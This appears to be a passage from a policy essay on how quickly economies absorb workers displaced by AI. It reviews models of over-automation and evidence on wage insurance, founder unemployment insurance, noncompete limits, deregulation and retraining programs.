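Firms and displaced workers value future income differently. As an invented example, suppose automation lowers total income by 100 this year, while workers are between jobs, and raises it by 115 three years from now. A firm that can borrow at 4 percent values the later gain at 102 today, so it automates. A displaced worker who has run out of savings and can borrow only on a credit card at 20 percent values it at 67 and would rather the firm waited. In a 2021 draft, Beraja and Zorzi described firms as effectively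 too patient because firms partly overlook how long workers take to move and how long the benefits take to arrive.

Both obstacles are necessary to the argument. If workers could move at once, they would have no long gap in income to cover. If they could borrow freely against their future wages, they would discount later income at the same interest rate as firms. A government could also remove the problem by giving displaced workers enough money at the right time, but the model rules this out.

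In the version of their model fitted to data, Beraja and Zorzi find that the best speed of automation is considerably slower than the market's and that slowing automation raises welfare by 4 percent. The gains are still important when the government provides generous social insurance. Their size depends on how slowly workers move, which the model takes as given. If declining dynamism slows workers' moves, it strengthens the case that the market automates too fast, but the model provides no evidence that dynamism has this effect.

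In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap*, firms also automate too much, because each ignores the sales its rivals lose when the workers it lays off spend less. The less of their old income displaced workers recover, the more firms over-automate, so poor absorption leads to more displacement than is good even for the firms themselves. If displaced workers typically moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little.

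Neither of these models is mainly about speed when the total amount of automation is fixed. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, takes that case, with displaced workers passing through a retraining system of limited size. The number who complete retraining in a period is

*M* = *Z*(1 − e^(−*ρU*/*Z*))

where *U* is the number of people in the queue, *Z* the most the system can handle and *ρ* the rate at which people would finish if there were no queue. Take a system that can handle 100 people a month, with *ρ* at 0.25. When 100 people are waiting, 22 finish each month. When 1,000 are waiting, 92 finish, so each person's monthly chance has fallen from 22 percent to 9. Some people give up and leave the labor force for good, often onto disability benefits or into early retirement.

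Levy Yeyati compares two paths that both end with AI doing 35 percent of today's work. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual level on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast one. Displacement peaks at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year on the slow path, about twice the rate of the invented shock above, and at nearly 9 percent on the fast one. The share of displaced workers who leave the labor force for good is 8 percent on the slow path and 26 percent on the fast one. The fast path would be worth it only if AI raised labor productivity by at least 7.2 percent once firms had fully adopted it.

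Each additional displaced worker also makes everyone else in the queue wait longer for a job. At the peak of the slow path, that delay costs the others the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, which no individual firm has to pay.

The 8 percent figure comes from data on displaced workers, but the 26 percent depends on the system's capacity, which Levy Yeyati sets equal to peak displacement on the slow path. A larger system would reduce the damage, and most displaced workers don't need formal retraining to find a job. The model also assumes that AI doesn't make the industries hiring displaced workers more productive. If it did, those industries could offer higher wages, and fewer people would give up.

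## Which policies could improve absorption?

Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a worse-paid job, has the best evidence of getting them back to work quickly. It works without any increase in the number of new firms. Policies that help people start firms can lead to more startups but still add few jobs overall, and there is very little evidence on how opening up AI markets would affect employment.

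### Insuring unemployed founders

An unemployed person who starts a business usually gives up a safe income for an uncertain one. A French reform agreed in 2001 removed much of this risk. Founders kept the right to their remaining unemployment benefits for up to three years in case the business failed. While the business earned less than those benefits, the benefits agency paid the difference, so a founder entitled to €1,200 a month whose shop earned €500 received another €700.

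The reform helped people who couldn't tell whether starting a business would earn them more or less than their benefits. People who were sure to earn more gained nothing from it, and people who were sure to earn less had no reason to start a business.

Hombert, Schoar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?*, compared industries by the share of new firms that were sole proprietorships, the form unemployed founders often choose. After the reform, the number of new firms grew by 14 percentage points more in the quarter of industries with the highest share than in the quarter with the lowest. The new firms were no more likely to close within two years and about as likely to hire, so the reform doesn't seem to have attracted weaker businesses.

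New firms created an estimated 9,000 extra jobs a year if payrolls already include the founders, or 24,000 if each founder counts as an additional job. But firms with up to five employees in the same industries lost about 8,000 jobs a year as the new firms competed with them. Hombert and colleagues conclude that employment rose only slightly overall. The productivity gain was clearer, because each worker at the new firms produced about €7,000 a year more than workers at the shrinking ones.

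These figures help estimate how many jobs existing firms would provide if there were fewer startups, which couldn't be estimated from hiring records. In France, small incumbents lost between a third and nine-tenths as many jobs as the extra startups created. If a fall in startups has the opposite effect, incumbents would make up for a good part of the missing startup jobs. The effect may differ in the United States, where starting a firm was already more common and unemployed people typically found work sooner.

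### Limiting noncompete agreements

A noncompete agreement bars workers from joining or starting a competitor after they leave. It can prevent new firms from forming and keep startups from hiring experienced staff. Displaced workers whose skills are worth most in one industry may be unable to join the employers most likely to hire them, although some states don't enforce these agreements against people who were laid off.

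The best evidence on restricting noncompetes concerns pay. In 2008, Oregon stopped enforcing them for hourly workers. A 2021 study in *Management Science* estimated that this raised those workers' average hourly pay by 2 to 3 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Khanna Introduces Bill to Restrict Noncompetes for Lower-Income Workers* (2026). The estimate covers hourly workers as a group, so it doesn't show whether laid-off workers found jobs faster.

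Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), predicted in 2024 that a national ban on noncompete agreements would produce more than 8,500 additional startups a year, according to the National Law Review. Her agency was proposing the ban, so the forecast was not neutral. Even if it was right and all of these startups hired someone, they would add only about 2.5 percent to the roughly 340,000 new employers a year that the Census Bureau's autumn 2026 projections imply.

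The FTC's ban on noncompete agreements never took effect. A district court ruled in August 2024 that the agency had no authority to issue it, and in September 2025 the FTC voted 3–1 to drop its appeals. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Khan's successor objected that the rule would have canceled 30 million existing contracts and overridden the laws of all fifty states. The agency now brings individual cases. Its first, against the pet cremation company Gateway Services, would free about 1,800 employees from noncompetes, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *Rule abandoned, crackdown continues*.

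Some states have gone further and restricted noncompetes for health care workers, according to Law360's *States Curb Healthcare Noncompetes After FTC Ban Fails*. This could matter for absorption, because health care is still adding jobs and employer concentration hurts its workers more than most.

Two bills in Congress would restrict noncompetes nationally. The Workforce Mobility Act, which Representatives Scott Peters and Tom Kean reintroduced in September 2026, would limit noncompetes except in certain cases (Congressman Scott Peters, *Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements, Boost Innovation and Productivity*, 2026). A bill that Representative Ro Khanna introduced in October covers only workers below an income limit, reportedly $100,000 a year. That limit would exclude many software developers, whose occupation is among the most exposed to AI.

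### Making it easier to open, grow and close a firm

The OECD recommends cutting paperwork and easing entry into industries such as retail and professional services. Its *Foundations for Growth and Competitiveness 2026* also recommends simpler insolvency rules, which can free a failing firm's staff and equipment sooner. The OECD's main aim is faster productivity growth, which may do little for displaced workers. Its November 2026 working paper on supporting dynamism has the same stated purpose.

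Andrews and Égert (2026), in *Regulation and growth reloaded*, studied 25 years of deregulation in retail and professional services. In the industries that buy from these sectors, the retail reforms raised labor productivity by a total of 1 percent and the professional services reforms by 1.5 percent, but neither had much effect on employment. The estimates don't show whether retailers and professional firms themselves hired more people.

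Regulation is also an uncertain explanation for the decline in dynamism. The burden of federal rules didn't predict which US industries had the largest startup surge after 2020, and Karahan and colleagues found that rising entry costs don't explain the earlier decline well.

Removing barriers to entry may also fail to help firms at the stage when they do most of their hiring. The OECD's *Why Europe produces far fewer billion-dollar start-ups* (2026), an analysis of more than 190,000 innovative startups, finds that firms face the biggest barriers when they try to grow. These include a shortage of late-stage finance and markets that are poorly integrated across borders.

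Some advocates of dynamism would also admit more immigrants. Lettieri and Fikri of the Economic Innovation Group propose this along with more construction and fewer barriers to changing jobs. If slower labor force growth caused much of the fall in entry, immigration should raise the startup rate. But in the demographic model, vacancies and job seekers would rise together, so a displaced worker's chances of finding a job would stay about the same.

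### Making young firms less risky to join

Startups need employees who are willing to share the risk of failure. Faccini, Kim and Miranda (2026) argue in *Safety in Unemployment and Risky Experimentation of Young Firms* that when workers lose less from unemployment, risky young firms can attract them for lower pay, so more founders try ambitious ideas.

Higher unemployment benefits can reduce the extra pay that riskier firms have to offer workers. In a simplified example, one firm has a 4 percent chance of closing each year and another has a 20 percent chance. If finding a new job takes four months and benefits replace half of pay, losing a job costs a worker two months' pay. The additional 16 percentage points of risk then cost the worker an average of 0.32 months' pay a year, so the riskier firm has to pay about 2.7 percent more. If the search takes eight months, it has to pay 5.3 percent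 more. Raising benefits to three-quarters of pay would bring the premium back to 2.7 percent.

The three economists tested this idea by asking a representative sample of Danes to choose between two such firms. They told some respondents to imagine that finding work would take twice as long as they expected, and others half as long. Doubling the search time raised the extra pay people wanted from the riskier firm by about 3.6 percentage points.

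Danish wage records for 2008 to 2023 fit this pattern. Where unemployed people found jobs faster, young firms with risky business models paid less relative to safer ones. This held even among employees of the same firm who lived in different areas. But other local conditions could affect both wages and job-finding, so this evidence is weaker than the survey experiment.

In Faccini and colleagues' model, better matching of workers to vacancies raises productivity by about 1 percent, mostly because more new firms take risks. The study didn't test an actual policy, and more generous benefits could also lengthen job searches by making it less urgent to find work.

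Their results also suggest that causation can run the other way, with slow absorption reducing dynamism. If AI made job searches longer, people would want more pay to join a startup, and fewer risky startups would form.

### Keeping AI markets open

Competition authorities can block takeovers or impose conditions on them, but there may be no takeover to block when a large company instead licenses a startup's technology and hires its staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection AI. A broader definition of a merger could cover such deals, but it would also reduce the payout that attracts some founders and investors. The FTC now wants to challenge mergers only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*, but that doesn't settle which AI deals it will challenge.

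Access rules would instead require dominant companies to supply compute, data or models to other firms on fair terms. The closest precedent is AT&T's 1956 patent settlement. Demand for semiconductors was growing anyway, though, so it's unclear how many of the new semiconductor firms resulted from the settlement.

The immediate effect on most employers would be small because AI is still a minor part of their costs. Data rules could matter more, for example by letting patients take their medical records to a new clinic.

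Cheaper AI could also displace more people, so access rules would improve absorption only if the extra sales and new firms created more jobs than the extra automation removed. The evidence so far does not show which effect would be larger.

### Wage insurance

Until 2022, the United States had a program called Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. It paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits. Workers aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead, which paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $45,000 to $35,000 a year received $5,000 a year. The maximum total was $10,000, according to the Century Foundation's *Improving Trade Adjustment Assistance*.

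*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Because other rules also change at that age, notably those for disability benefits, the study subtracted the difference between the same age groups at firms whose applications to the program had failed. The data covered 76,500 workers.

Being eligible for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. The effect disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, excluding the insurance payments, than those just too young to qualify, who had earned about $69,000 on average. They had also spent nearly four months less out of work. The government recovered more in taxes and saved benefits than it paid out.

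The insurance's effect didn't depend on new firms. Eligible workers joined firms about as old as those other workers joined. They benefited about as much where local unemployment was high as where it was low. They also didn't end up in worse-paid jobs, which had been a concern because the insurance pays more when the new wage is lower.

Eligibility shortened the first period out of work by about three months. By comparison, the worst case based on the German hiring data lengthens the average search by about three weeks. (The two groups differ, since older workers displaced by trade tend to search for a long time and have more time to save.)

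A much larger program might achieve less, because if the number of vacancies stayed fixed, some insured workers would get jobs that other people would otherwise have taken. Hyman and colleagues caution that their estimates don't account for such effects. Dynamism might matter more at that scale, because a national program would work better if firms responded to more willing applicants by opening more positions.

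Program rules also affect results. In a Canadian experiment, wage insurance replaced a more generous 75 percent of lost wages but had only modest effects, partly because people had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. A German program had few participants, perhaps because people had to apply before starting the new job. A version for office workers displaced by AI would need a cap above $10,000, which covers little of the loss when someone's pay falls from $150,000 a year to $110,000.

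### Retraining

Evaluations of retraining under the same US program have produced conflicting results. The results in the table come from *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026).

| Evaluation | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reynolds and Palatucci, 2011 | Participants who trained and participants who didn't | Training raised the chance of having a job by 10 to 12 percentage points |
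| Mathematica, 2012 | Participants and other unemployed people over four years | Net loss to society of $53,802 per participant |
| Hyman, 2018 | Workers whose applications went to more lenient or stricter officials, over ten years | Retraining raised earnings by about $50,000 |

Hyman's design is the most convincing because chance largely determined which official handled an application, whereas people who choose to train may differ from those who don't. The Mathematica evaluation also covered the 2007–09 recession and stopped after four years, when participants had only just caught up with the comparison group. In Hyman's data, the gains faded in states where training was short.

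These results may not apply to ordinary retraining, because the trade program spent $13,623 per participant on training, while the general federal program for displaced workers spent $2,861. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study of Virginia workers, found that wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

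The program's larger failure was that it reached few people. Chinese imports eliminated up to 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but from 2004 to 2006 the program covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Even in 2010, its busiest year since 1980, it approved about 280,000 workers. Goldman's ten-year forecast for AI implies 1.5 million displaced workers a year.

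Workers also had to show that trade had caused their job loss. The program rejected all 26 applications from its first six years. Proving that AI caused a layoff would be even harder, since companies' explanations change so much from month to month. Leibenluft therefore suggests making most help available to all displaced workers, whatever the cause.

### Choosing policies while the hypothesis is uncertain

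Much of the disagreement is about who creates barriers to entry. People who blame incumbents want stronger competition policy, and Akcigit and Ates's finding that knowledge spreads more slowly from leading firms supports that view. Others blame governments. *Competitiveness and Growth*, a statement by the lobby group Business at OECD, attributes the loss of dynamism to years of growing barriers, bureaucracy and taxes. The Australian Productivity Commission's *Reducing barriers to business dynamism* (2026) reports that company boards spent 55 percent of their time on compliance in 2025, up from 24 percent ten years earlier. But the Australian government told the commission to leave out merger rules, so its inquiry can't show whether deregulation would help more than competition policy.

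Both sides can support some measures, such as simpler insolvency rules. They disagree about banning noncompetes, because a ban restricts what companies may put in contracts so that workers can join or start competing firms.

The unions' advisory committee to the OECD, TUAC, has a different objection. Its *New OECD Foundations for Growth and Competitiveness neglects inequality and demand* (2026) argues that the OECD pays too little attention to whether people can afford what firms produce. This matters most in a slump, when firms may have no reason to hire even if starting a business is easy.

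If dynamism has little effect on re-employment, wage insurance would still be worth having, because it got people back to work without more startups. French-style insurance for founders would still raise productivity, and limits on noncompetes for hourly workers would probably still raise their pay. The case for startup subsidies as a jobs program is weaker, since it depends on new firms hiring people other firms wouldn't. Nokia's grants to founders seem to have produced few additional firms for their cost.

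Wage insurance does nothing for graduates who have never had a job, because they have no previous wage to insure. They are also the group AI seems to have affected most so far. US startups disproportionately hire young workers, so if the dynamism hypothesis is right, measures that increase firm entry could matter more to these graduates than to the displaced workers most of these programs were designed to help.
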